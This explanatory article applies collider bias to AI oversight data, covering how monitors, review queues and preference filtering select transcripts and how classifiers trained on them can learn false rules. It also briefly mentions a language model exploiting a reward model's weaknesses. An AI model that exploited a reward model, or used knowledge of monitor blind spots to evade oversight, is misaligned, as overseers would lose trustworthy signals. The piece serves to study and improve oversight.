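# Collider bias and selection effects in AI oversight and feedback data

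## Where oversight data are selected, and what a collider is

Collider bias is a statistical error that comes from looking only at cases that passed some filter. If two things both help a case pass, they can be correlated among the cases that passed, even though they are unrelated in the whole population. Epidemiologists have worried about this since the 1940s, mostly because so much medical research relies on hospital patients. They also call it Berkson's bias, after the statistician Joseph Berkson.

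Companies that develop AI systems also work with filtered data. They want to detect bad behavior in their models and train better ones, but a popular model produces far more text than people can read. People therefore read only a small part of it, and that part is rarely a random sample. Often it consists of conversations that an automated system flagged as suspicious or that a user complained about. Data on which responses people prefer are filtered too, in a different way. Developers then train new models on the data that remain, and those models may learn correlations that the filtering created and that do not exist in the full data.

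### From model output to training signal

Oversight and feedback data start as transcripts, which record a conversation between a user and a language model or, when the model works as an agent, the steps it took and the commands it ran. Many transcripts never become oversight or feedback data. Anthropic's help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four ways in which a consumer's chat with Claude can be used to improve the company's models. The user may have allowed it in the settings, submitted the chat with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or opted in some other way, such as by joining a tester programme. The chat may also be flagged for safety review, after which Anthropic may use it to train models for its Safeguards team. If the user has neither opted in nor submitted the chat, it can become training data only if it is flagged.

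Flags typically come from a monitor, an automated system that scores transcripts and passes some of them to people. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran a monitor over its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 transcripts set off moderate-severity alerts and went to human investigators, and none reached the highest severity level, so the monitor gave people reason to open at most one transcript in ten thousand. Many of the moderate-severity alerts came from OpenAI staff who were deliberately provoking the system to test it.

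Published rates of bad behaviour also depend on monitoring. Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs) from its model Mythos 5.1. This figure counts only what the monitoring caught, so it leaves out any behaviour the monitoring cannot detect.

Human review selects the data further, because reviewers have limited time. An older statement, Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes rules and thresholds that trigger reviews, and a queue in which people audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. A reviewer who sees mostly edge cases, which the automated rules could not settle, gets an unrepresentative picture of the traffic. A random audit, in which people review items drawn at random regardless of the monitor's output, would give a more accurate picture.

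Reviewed transcripts can then serve as examples for a safety classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to the text recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that keeps copies of companies' policies, it has the company update its classifiers with data from monitoring, incident response, a bug bounty programme that rewards people for finding weaknesses, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model on purpose. All of these sources supply cases that somebody noticed or went looking for, so they add no data on incidents that nobody noticed.

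Preference data are collected separately, from annotators who may be paid raters or ordinary users. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one, which gives a preference pair. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Even when annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, developers often reduce the answer to a binary label before training.

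A binary label cannot record a tie, so the developer can drop the pair, pick a winner at random or switch to a different formula. When annotators disagree about a pair, the developer can use the majority label or drop the pair. Developers also discard whole batches. In Lambert's account of buying data from a vendor, a team should expect to discard a larger share of the early deliveries because of quality problems. Where the feedback comes from thumbs buttons, users who do not click leave no label. It is hard to establish how much of this selection happens inside the leading companies. Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods for collecting it.

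Developers use the surviving pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in a survey for statisticians:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The formula allows only two outcomes, A or B, so it cannot represent ties. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues work through, the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, and training becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Any feature that separates winners from losers in the surviving pairs, such as accuracy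 or length, can therefore receive a weight.

The last step is to train the language model to produce responses that score well. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, partly because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may otherwise exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of getting better. One such weakness is reliance on a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label is meant to measure. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but still learn from preference pairs, so they are also affected by how those pairs were filtered.

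### Berkson's hospital patients

Dropping data can create new correlations when the chance of keeping an item depends on the variables whose relationship matters. If a developer discarded transcripts at random, the dataset would be smaller but would have no new correlations.

Berkson worked at the Mayo Clinic. *Why entanglement?* (2022), a paper that applies his idea to quantum physics, describes him as a physicist, physician and statistician, and adds that he was not the first to notice the effect. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946), Berkson examined the common research practice of comparing one group of hospital patients with another. He used a hypothetical study of whether gallbladder disease contributes to diabetes. The researcher takes the diabetics in a hospital, uses patients with faulty eyesight as a control group, and counts how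 many in each group have gallbladder disease. The hospital data can show an association that doesn't exist in the population, because each disease has its own probability of bringing a person to the hospital, and these probabilities combine in people who have more than one disease.

A simpler version with invented numbers makes the size of the effect plain. Suppose that diabetes and gallbladder disease are independent and that each affects 10% of people. The chance of being in hospital is 1% for someone with neither disease, 50% for someone with one and 75% for someone with both. In a town of 10,000 people, that gives:

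| | People in town | Chance of admission | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Diabetes only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |

Of the 525 inpatients with diabetes, 75 (14%) have gallbladder disease. Of the 531 inpatients without diabetes, 450 (85%) have it. In the town, the rate is 10% for both groups. A doctor who saw only the inpatients would conclude that diabetes strongly protects people from gallbladder disease. The counts are correct, and a larger hospital would not remove the association. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) point out in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* that associations with a structural source, unlike chance associations, do not shrink as the sample grows.

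This happens because an inpatient without diabetes must have been admitted for some other reason, which in this town is nearly always gallbladder disease. An inpatient with diabetes already has a reason to be there, so their chance of having gallbladder disease stays close to the town's rate. When one cause accounts for the admission, the other becomes less likely, an effect that Hardt and Recht (2021) call "explaining away" in their machine-learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*.

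The false correlation can be positive or negative, depending on how selection works, as *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) notes for Berkson's own example. It is negative when the admission chance for people with both diseases, multiplied by the chance for people with neither, is smaller than the product of the two chances for people with one disease. Here the first product is 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 and the second is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the correlation is negative. If a single disease raised the chance of admission only to 5%, the second product would be 0.0025 and the correlation would be positive. About 63% of the diabetic inpatients would then have gallbladder disease, against 36% of the others. When the two products are equal, selection creates no correlation.

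Berkson's argument does not apply to a trait that makes no difference to who is selected, because selection then creates no correlation with that trait. In the early 1950s, much of the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer came from hospital patients, and Kraus (1954), in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic*, thought that suspicion of such data had gone too far. Kraus imagined a million people, 60% of them smokers, with no link between smoking and lung cancer. If hospitals hold half of the lung cancer patients and 0.5% of everyone else, smokers make up 60% of both the lung cancer patients in hospital and the controls, just as they do in the population. Kraus argued that smoking, unlike gallbladder disease, does not by itself send people to hospital, so a smoker with a given illness is as likely to be admitted as a non-smoker with the same illness.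 Kraus called this assumption only "most probably correct", but the conclusion follows if it is true.

### Colliders and confounders

In the town above, admission is a collider, meaning a variable that two or more others cause. The name comes from causal diagrams, where the arrows from the causes point into it, as in diabetes → admission ← gallbladder disease. A confounder is a common cause, so the arrows point away from it. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, people who carry matches get more lung cancer than people who don't, although matches are harmless, because smoking leads people to carry matches and also causes cancer.

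Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases with the same value of it. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a confounder can cause bias "if it is *not* conditioned on", while a collider can cause bias if it is. For example, the link between matches and cancer disappears when we compare smokers only with smokers and non-smokers only with non-smokers, but comparing inpatients only with inpatients creates a link that was not there before. Hardt and Recht warn that the common habit of controlling for as many variables as possible can do harm for this reason.

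Filtering data on an effect of a collider can also cause collider bias. In another example from Hernán and colleagues, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease, and doctors prescribe a diuretic to people with heart disease. The gene variant and smoking are then correlated among people who take the diuretic, although both affect the prescription only through the disease. AI datasets are often filtered in this way, since a transcript may pass through an alert, a review and an escalation before anyone trains on it.

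Statisticians often write the filter as a selection variable S, with S = 1 for items that enter the dataset and S = 0 for the rest. The two causes may already be associated before selection. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* includes this case, in which looking at only one value of S changes the association, which can weaken, strengthen or change sign.

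### A flag as a collider

In AI oversight, a monitor takes the place of the hospital. It can flag a transcript because the model really did help someone do harm, or because the text is full of alarming words, even though the user was plotting a crime novel or asking how to kill a stuck process on a server. Real harm and alarming words are both causes of a flag (harm → flag ← words).

Suppose alarming language and real harm are unrelated across all of the model's traffic. If a flagged transcript contains no alarming words, something else must have triggered the monitor, and real harm is a likely candidate. If it does contain alarming words, they already explain the flag, so harm is less likely. Alarming language is therefore negatively correlated with harm among flagged transcripts. A safety classifier trained on these transcripts might learn to treat violent vocabulary as a sign of safety,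 even if reviewers label every transcript correctly.

In real traffic, harmful conversations probably contain more alarming words than harmless ones, so the filter may only weaken an existing positive correlation. A monitor that reacts mainly when harm and alarming words occur together could instead strengthen that correlation, like the hospital that seldom admits people with a single disease.

Some of the correlation may also come from a confounder, such as topic. Conversations about explosives, for example, contain both more alarming words and more real harm, so the two are correlated in the full traffic before any monitor sees it. A classifier that relies on vocabulary because of this correlation may have a fault worth fixing, but reviewing every transcript would not fix it.

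In the hospital example above, the correlation among the selected cases follows from arithmetic, but that doesn't settle whether a model trained on those cases learns something false. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) discusses studies that could use only people who had taken a COVID-19 test. A model that predicts positive results, built on people tested in London, can work well in the North East of England as long as the same sorts of people get tested there. Collider bias may even improve its predictions. The model will do worse, though, if it is used to predict infection in the general population. Similarly, a safety classifier trained on flagged transcripts is in the first situation if it handles only flagged transcripts, and in the second if it screens every message.

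## When selecting data changes what a model learns

A classifier trained on flagged transcripts can misclassify the rest of the traffic. Whether it does depends mainly on the selection ratio, which is how often the filter selects harmful transcripts relative to harmless ones that look the same to the classifier.

### The selection ratio

Let Y be the label, with Y = 1 for a harmful transcript and Y = 0 for a harmless one, and let x be everything about the transcript that the classifier receives as input. The developer wants the classifier to estimate P(Y = 1 | x), the chance that a transcript with features x is harmful. Training on filtered data teaches it P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1) instead, which is the same chance among selected transcripts only. The gap between the two depends on a pair of selection rates:

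a(x) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, x), the chance of selection for a harmful transcript with features x

b(x) = P(S = 1 | Y = 0, x), the chance of selection for a harmless transcript with the same features

By Bayes' rule, the chances among selected transcripts are:

P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1) = a(x) · P(Y = 1 | x) / P(S = 1 | x)

P(Y = 0 | x, S = 1) = b(x) · P(Y = 0 | x) / P(S = 1 | x)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes the shared denominator. What remains is a statement about odds, meaning the chance of something divided by the chance of its opposite:

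odds of harm given x among selected transcripts = odds of harm given x in all traffic × a(x)/b(x)

For example, suppose that 1% of transcripts are harmful whether or not they contain alarming words. Among transcripts without alarming words, the monitor flags 50% of harmful ones and 5% of harmless ones, a ratio of 10. Among transcripts with alarming words, it flags 90% and 45%, a ratio of 2. The odds of harm are 1 to 99 before flagging, so among flagged transcripts they are 10 to 99 (about 9% harmful) without alarming words and 2 to 99 (about 2%) with them. A classifier trained on the flagged transcripts with only this feature would associate alarming words with a lower risk of harm.

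Selection adds log(a(x)/b(x)) to the log-odds. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, use this to shrink huge datasets. They keep mostly the items that a rough first model predicts badly, train on those, and then subtract the shift, which they know because they chose the selection rates. A developer whose data come from flags and complaints usually doesn't know the selection rates a(x) and b(x).

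### Selection on features, on labels and on both

Suppose the filter depends on x alone, for example because a company reviews long transcripts more often than short ones and the classifier can see their length. Harmful and harmless transcripts with the same x are then equally likely to be selected, so a(x) = b(x) and the ratio is 1. The dataset contains too many long transcripts, but the share of harmful ones at each value of x is correct. A model flexible enough to fit a separate rate for each x will learn the right rates wherever some data remain.

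If the filter depends only on the label, it changes the probabilities a classifier learns but not how it ranks texts. For example, a developer who keeps every harmful transcript and a random 1% of the harmless ones keeps harmful transcripts at 100 times the rate of harmless ones, for every text x. A classifier trained on this data would give a text with a 1% chance of being harmful a probability of about 50%. It would raise far too many alarms in real traffic, but it would still rank texts in the right order.

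In a logistic regression, where the log-odds are an intercept plus a weighted sum of the features, this kind of selection shifts the intercept but leaves the weights unchanged. Only the logistic curve has this property. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the shift as log(p1/p0), where p1 and p0 are the selection rates for positive and negative cases. In the example, that is log 100, or about 4.6. Epidemiologists rely on the weights staying the same in case-control studies, which recruit people who have a disease and compare them with people who don't.

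If selection depends on both x and the label, the ratio can vary with x, which can make the weights wrong too. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, analyse a ratio that differs between social groups. They discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. The data behind the tax administration's model relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues think it plausible that people were quicker to report a foreign national than a Dutch national for the same offence.

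In a hypothetical example, 2% of each group commits fraud, and tips reach 1% of the honest people in each group, 30% of the foreign fraudsters and 10% of the Dutch ones. The ratios are then 30 and 10. Even if investigators established the truth in every reported case, a model trained on their findings would estimate the fraud rate at 38% for foreign nationals and 17% for the Dutch.

Selecting on both the inputs and the label doesn't distort the weights if the two influences multiply. For example, a filter might keep long transcripts twice as often as short ones, and harmful transcripts ten times as often as harmless ones at either length. Because the ratio of harmful to harmless retention rates is 10 at both lengths, only the intercept changes. The formula also applies to preference pairs, with Y = 1 if annotators chose response A, although a filter that drops narrow wins for either response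 selects on the margin as well as the winner.

A filter can also produce an uneven ratio without using the label, if it uses a hidden cause of the label, such as account history. Suppose users ask a model about chemistry and about locks, and 10% of the users asking about each topic have a record of past violations. Chemistry questions are harmful 20% of the time when they come from users with a record and 1% of the time otherwise, or 2.9% overall. Lock questions are harmful 2.9% of the time whether or not the user has a record. The company reviews 80% of chats from users with a record and 2% of the rest.

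Among the reviewed chats, 16.5% of chemistry questions and 2.9% of lock questions are harmful. A classifier that receives only the text would learn that chemistry questions are nearly six times as likely to be harmful, although the two are equally likely to be harmful across all traffic. Harmful chemistry questions come mostly from users with a record, so the company reviews 56% of them but only 8% of the harmless ones. Selecting on the text (x) and a hidden cause of harm (Y) therefore amounts to selecting on x and Y.

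*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies data in which past decision-makers determined which cases were labelled, using information that the model lacks. A model's measured error on the labelled cases may then differ from its true error, and collecting more data of the same kind would not correct the difference.

### When the true rate can be recovered

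Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) proved in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that, given a causal diagram and no outside data, P(Y | x) can be recovered from selected data if and only if S is independent of Y given x. For a yes-or-no label, this means a(x) = b(x) for every x.

The condition is clearly sufficient. The proof that it is necessary uses two worlds that produce identical data. For example, suppose half of all transcripts are harmful in one world, and a filter keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. In the other world, 90% of transcripts are harmful, and the filter keeps harmful and harmless ones at the same rate. Both worlds yield a dataset that is 90% harmful, so nobody could tell from it which world it came from.

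Outside information can rescue the estimate. Let C be the additional information that the filter used, such as account history. If S is independent of Y given x and C together, and the developer knows how common each value of C is across all traffic, then Bareinboim and colleagues recover the true rate by averaging:

P(Y | x) = Σ P(Y | x, c, S = 1) · P(c | x), summing over the values c

In the chemistry example, the harm rate in reviewed chats is 20% for users with a record and 1% for users without one. According to traffic logs, 10% of the people asking have a record. Weighting the two rates by these shares gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%, which is the correct overall rate. The company needs account histories for all traffic but labels only for the reviewed chats.

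Banks have a similar problem. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Hafer and Marx, 2025) uses it as a running example. A bank learns whether someone defaults only if it grants the loan. It can still estimate how default depends on income across all applicants if it has data on their spending and other circumstances, and if these account for every link between approval and default. The second condition is an assumption about how loan officers decide, and the bank's records of past loans can't fully confirm it.

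### Flags that depend only on the text

If a monitor flags texts based only on their content, and the classifier later receives the same full text, then a(x) = b(x) for every text. Collider bias would therefore disappear with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, at least for the kinds of text the monitor sometimes flags.

This makes the simplest worry about alarming words much weaker. In the example with selection ratios of 10 and 2, x recorded only whether such words were present. The monitor could select harmful transcripts at a higher rate at each value of x because it was responding to something else in the text, perhaps the dangerous instructions themselves. A classifier that also receives those instructions does not have to infer harm from the vocabulary.

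Collider bias returns when the filter uses evidence of harm that is missing from the classifier's input. A user who reports a chat may know what happened afterwards, such as whether the advice made someone ill. Account history can also supply such evidence, as the chemistry questions showed. Reviewers who choose which transcripts to keep may prefer those they have already judged harmful, in which case selection depends on the label itself. Even an automatic monitor can introduce the bias if it reads an AI agent's whole log while the classifier gets only the final message.

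Real classifiers also fall short of the limit, and their errors can resemble collider bias but have a different cause. Some errors arise because certain transcripts never enter the data. Suppose that a transcript is harmful exactly when it contains working instructions, and that the monitor flags everything with instructions or alarming words. The rules "harmful if it contains instructions" and "harmful unless it contains alarming words and no instructions" both fit the flagged data perfectly. They disagree only about transcripts with neither feature, which the monitor never flags. A classifier that learned the second rule would call every ordinary conversation harmful.

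If reviewers label only flagged transcripts, labeling more of them still leaves the unflagged ones unlabeled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections for sample selection assume every case has some chance of entering the sample. When some cases have no chance, the model has to extrapolate to them, and may do so wrongly.

Limited model capacity is another source of error. Fithian and Hastie give a fictitious example in which eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A logistic regression with no term for this interaction estimates a single effect of oatmeal for everyone. The estimated odds ratio is about 4.0 in the full population, so oatmeal looks harmful, but about 0.44 in a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so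 oatmeal looks protective.

Balancing the sample changed the weight on oatmeal, even though selecting on the label alone should have left it unchanged. Hardly anyone without a family history gets the disease, so in the full population the fit mostly follows people with a family history. Balancing gives people without one much more influence. A developer who balances harmful and harmless transcripts could get a similar reversal if the classifier is too simple. Adding the interaction to the model would fix the reversal, but the error about chemistry questions would remain however flexible the model was.

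Small samples produce chance correlations as well, and these do shrink as data accumulate.

### What decides the sign

In the hospital example, the direction of the false correlation came from comparing two products of admission chances. Dividing one product by the other also gives its strength. Write s11 for the chance of selection when both causes are present, s10 and s01 when only one is, and s00 when neither is. If the causes are independent in the population, the odds ratio between them among selected items is:

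s11 · s00 / (s10 · s01)

An odds ratio of 1 means no association, a value below 1 means a negative association, and a value above 1 means a positive one. If one cause is the label and the other is x, the selection ratio a(x)/b(x) is s11/s10 when x is present and s01/s00 when x is absent. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula above.

| Selection rule | s11 | s10 | s01 | s00 | Odds ratio among selected items |
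|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cause is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both or neither | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Multiplicative: one cause doubles the chance, the other triples it | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

The top row comes from an example in *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables*. A hundred people attend a party, half of them eat tainted food, and 10% of each half already have flu. The food and the flu each always cause a fever, and a fifth of the guests with neither have a fever anyway. Among the guests with a fever, 10% of those who ate the food have flu, compared with 36% of those who didn't. If fever had no other causes, every guest with a fever who hadn't eaten the food would have flu, and the odds ratio would be 0.

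The same paper adapts one of Berkson's tables, in which the false correlation is positive. Hospitals admit 0.41% of people with neither disease, 0.56% of those with diabetes only, 0.45% of those with gallbladder disease only and 0.93% of those with both. Among inpatients, the odds ratio between the two diseases is 1.5. Gallbladder disease affects 4.9% of inpatients with diabetes and 3.3% of those without it, although it affects 3% of both groups in the population.

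If the causes are already associated in the population, selection multiplies their odds ratio by the same factor. For example, alarming words might predict harm with an odds ratio of 5 in all traffic. If a monitor's selection factor were 0.2, as in the party example, the odds ratio among flagged transcripts would be 1, and the words would seem to carry no information about harm.

The items that a filter rejects are also a selected group, with each selection rate s replaced by 1 − s. In the multiplicative example, the selected items show no false association, but the rejected items have an odds ratio of 0.64. Whenever both causes raise the chance of selection, the false association is negative in at least one of the two groups. People who study only unflagged transcripts, perhaps to find what the monitor missed, therefore also have to consider collider bias.

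For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers used an extreme version of "both or neither" to give a language model a bad habit. They filtered a set of restaurant reviews, keeping only positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that didn't. After training on the resulting 4,038 examples, the model predicted a positive verdict whenever ambiance came up.

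This is good evidence that a filter can teach a language model a false rule, but not that collider bias would have persisted with unlimited data. Most restaurant reviews make their verdict clear, so the filter came close to selecting on the text alone. The model learned the false rule mainly because of a gap in the data, which contained no bad reviews that mentioned the ambiance. This is still a problem for developers, because even without an uneven selection ratio, a model can learn a false rule when an easy one fits all the examples it has.

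### A test on BERT and RoBERTa

The correlations in the restaurant reviews were planted. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, looked for naturally occurring ones in BERT and RoBERTa, two models that predict missing words. Men and women have existed in roughly equal numbers in every period and country, so date and gender are independent in the general population. But getting a Wikipedia biography takes access to education, money and public life, which has depended on a person's gender and on when and where they lived. Access is therefore a collider (date → access ← gender), and training a model on Wikipedia limits its data to people who had enough access.

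To test this, McMilin wrote simple sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and recorded how much probability the models gave to male and female words in the blank. There were over 700 sentences for each of three categories, which were dates, countries and subreddits (topic forums on Reddit). The dates ran from 1801 to 2011, the countries were the ten lowest and ten highest in the World Economic Forum's ranking of gender equality, and the subreddits were ordered by their share of female commenters. No sentence mentioned old age, because in many places elderly women outnumber elderly men.

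The correlations between position in each list and the probability of a word of each gender were:

| | BERT, female | RoBERTa, female | BERT, male | RoBERTa, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.83 | 0.76 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Country | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.70 | −0.53 |
| Subreddit | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.30 |

Both models gave female words higher probability for later dates and for countries with more gender equality. To get a rough upper limit, McMilin also trained a BERT model on about 105,000 Wikipedia biographies to predict gendered words. Its correlation for dates was 0.93.

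The subreddits served as a control. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had shared, while BERT's didn't, so only RoBERTa should have picked up a link between subreddits and gender. The results fit this prediction, although McMilin asks for more robust testing. The subreddit names also aren't gender-neutral, since the list runs from video games and American football to "relationships". And a model that had learned which subreddits men and women comment in would produce the same correlation without a collider.

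The correlations are real, but it is much less certain that selection caused them. McMilin drew the causal diagram from "intuition and domain knowledge" and did not test it against other diagrams. Real historical differences are an obvious alternative explanation. Men held nearly all public offices in 1850, so even a complete and accurate record of that year's politics would mostly mention men. Writers also used "he" for a person of unknown sex far more often in the past than they do now. Either would link early dates to male pronouns even if the training data included everything ever written.

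The disagreement is partly about which population matters. If the models should reflect everyone who was ever a teenager, the link between date and gender is false, and it is fair to say that selection into the written record contributed to it. The link is correct if the models should predict text. McMilin accepts that the correlations may hold for Wikipedia entries but does not expect them to hold for people in general.

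Later work supports one step of the argument by suggesting that models copy associations from their training text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed several language models through training and found that biases appear very early, along with basic language ability. Most types of bias are stronger where stereotyped words occur together more often in the model's own training text. Models would presumably copy these associations whether selection, history or writing habits had put them there.

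*Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2022), a follow-up, examines when such a link affects a model's answers. The 2024 published version covers models up to GPT-4 Turbo Preview. It includes a simulation in which a filter keeps about 5% of cases, making two independent variables correlated among the cases that remain. This false correlation barely affects the link between input and label when the input contains a real cause of the label, but carries over to that link when it doesn't.

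Sentences about a doctor showed the same pattern. RoBERTa's larger version completed each sentence twice, once with an early date in the text and once with a late one. Changing the date moved the probabilities by 0.1 percentage points when the text made clear that the pronoun referred to a man, by 0.5 when it referred to a woman, and by 16 when the text said "someone" instead. The contrast was less clear across the whole set of occupations. McMilin used the size of the date effect to guess which sentences left the gender open. Averaged across the two kinds of sentence, the guesses were right 84% of the time with RoBERTa but only 62% with GPT-4, compared with 50% by chance.

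The selection ratio accounts for the doctor sentences. It multiplies the odds, so it barely changes the prediction when the text already puts the odds near zero or infinity, and it matters most when the text leaves the answer open. For a safety classifier, the most affected inputs would be those that a student and a poisoner might word the same way. But the doctor sentences don't show where the link between date and gender came from, because a link that came from history or from old writing habits would also fade once the text stated the person's gender.

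## How large collider bias is in medical data

Medical researchers can sometimes measure collider bias because they have data on the people a selection process excluded. Nobody can do this for Wikipedia biographies, since there is no list of all the people who never got one, so nobody can check how much their absence explains what BERT and RoBERTa learned. In medicine, a survey may cover a whole population including its hospital patients, or a census may cover the people who declined to join a study. Researchers can then compute the same correlation with and without the excluded people. The differences they have found range from negligible to large enough to change a correlation's sign.

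### Hospital patients in a household survey

Berkson's 1946 argument used only arithmetic, and for three decades nobody showed that it mattered in real hospital data. Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues tested it in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias* (1978), using household surveys that had asked random samples of the public about their illnesses and recent hospital stays. The hospital patients were a subset of the people surveyed, so any difference between the patients and the full sample had to come from who went into hospital, or from chance.

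*Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979) reprinted two comparisons from the test, which Sackett had co-authored. Among all 2,784 people, respiratory disease was practically unrelated to disease of the bones and joints, with an odds ratio of 1.06. Among the 257 who had been in hospital in the previous six months, the odds ratio was 4.06. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the association changed from positive to negative, with an odds ratio of 1.89 in the population and 0.37 among the hospital patients.

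The admission rates account for both changes. The last column applies the formula s11 · s00 / (s10 · s01) to them:

| Pair of conditions | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Selection factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory; bones and joints | 5 of 17 (29%) | 15 of 207 (7%) | 18 of 184 (10%) | 219 of 2,376 (9%) | 3.8 |
| Allergic or metabolic; fatigue | 1 of 13 (8%) | 21 of 136 (15%) | 27 of 127 (21%) | 208 of 2,508 (8%) | 0.19 |

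These factors are based on very few people. Only five hospital patients had both conditions in the first pair, and only one did in the second. A standard 95% interval for the odds ratio of 4.06 runs from about 1.3 to 12. The interval for 0.37 runs from about 0.05 to 2.8, which includes the population's 1.89, so the apparent reversal could be due to chance. Sackett also presents the two pairs as examples from a larger set of comparisons, and they may be more extreme than the rest. The test is decent evidence that Berkson's bias occurs in practice, but weak evidence of how large it usually is.

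Sackett also describes a case in which removing one selection effect may have introduced another. In a hospital's tumour registry, women with cancer of the womb lining were far more likely than other patients to have taken oestrogen after the menopause, with an odds ratio of 9.8. Horwitz and Feinstein suspected that oestrogen was causing bleeding, which led doctors to look for cancers they would otherwise have missed. When they compared only women who had had the same investigation of the womb, the odds ratio fell to 1.7. But if oestrogen and cancer both cause bleeding, and bleeding leads to the investigation, then having the investigation is a collider. Restricting the data to women who had it would push the odds ratio down, perhaps too far.

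### People tested for COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, British tests went mainly to hospital patients with severe symptoms and to health workers. Griffith and colleagues examined how tested people differed from other participants in UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers. In April 2020, 1,410 participants had test data. Of 2,556 characteristics, 811 (32%) were associated with being tested, after correcting for the number of comparisons. These characteristics included frailty, medication, air pollution and ancestry.

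Any of those 811 characteristics could show a false association with infection among the tested participants. But nobody knew how many untested participants were infected, so the count does not show how large any false association would be.

Research on ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, gives some idea of how much results can vary. In data from a British symptom-tracking app, people who took these drugs were twice as likely to report symptoms suggesting COVID-19, after adjustment for age, weight, sex, diabetes and heart disease. An earlier, smaller batch of the same data gave an odds ratio above four. Among app users who had been tested, the drugs appeared mildly protective.

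Griffith and colleagues think differences in selection are the simplest explanation. People who take heart medication or have symptoms may watch their health more closely and be keener to use such an app. The app's researchers calculated that selection could produce the whole association, but this does not prove that it did. The change from reported symptoms to test results may also explain some of the reversal.

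Some studies found fewer smokers than expected among COVID-19 patients. Griffith and colleagues modelled a population where smoking has no effect on infection, and where smokers make up 27% of the population but only 5% of the sample. They then varied how strongly infection, alone and in combination with smoking, affected a person's chance of entering the sample. In 40% of the combinations of values they tried, smoking appeared to at least double or halve the odds of infection. That percentage depends on the range of values they chose, so it is not the chance that a real study is this wrong.

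Fenton (2020), in *Why most studies into COVID19 risk factors may be producing flawed conclusions*, replied to an early version of this work. Fenton agreed with its main point but found the smoking example oversimplified, and rebuilt it with explicit probabilities. In the simpler of his models, 10% of both smokers and non-smokers have COVID-19. Among smokers, 10% of the infected and 5% of the uninfected are tested. Among non-smokers, the rates are 25% and 10%. As a result, 18% of tested smokers and 22% of tested non-smokers are infected, an odds ratio of 0.8.

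A more realistic model adds health workers, who smoke less than other people, get severe COVID-19 more often and are much more likely to take a test. In this model, 15% of tested smokers and 17% of tested non-smokers have severe disease. Part of that gap is due to confounding, because smokers are less likely to work in health care. Even before any selection, 1.05% of smokers in the model have severe disease, compared with 1.12% of non-smokers.

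Fenton thought the combination was more dangerous for risk factors that are common among health workers, such as stress. In that model, stress raises the risk of severe disease, but among people who were tested, 10.6% of those with stress have severe disease, compared with 15.9% of those without it. These probabilities are all assumed, but they show that plausible testing rules can reverse a true effect. The false associations in Fenton's smoking models are much smaller than twofold.

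### Volunteers in UK Biobank

UK Biobank allows a direct measurement because its volunteers are also a filtered group. It invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) found that the volunteers smoked less, were less often obese and reported fewer health conditions than the general population.

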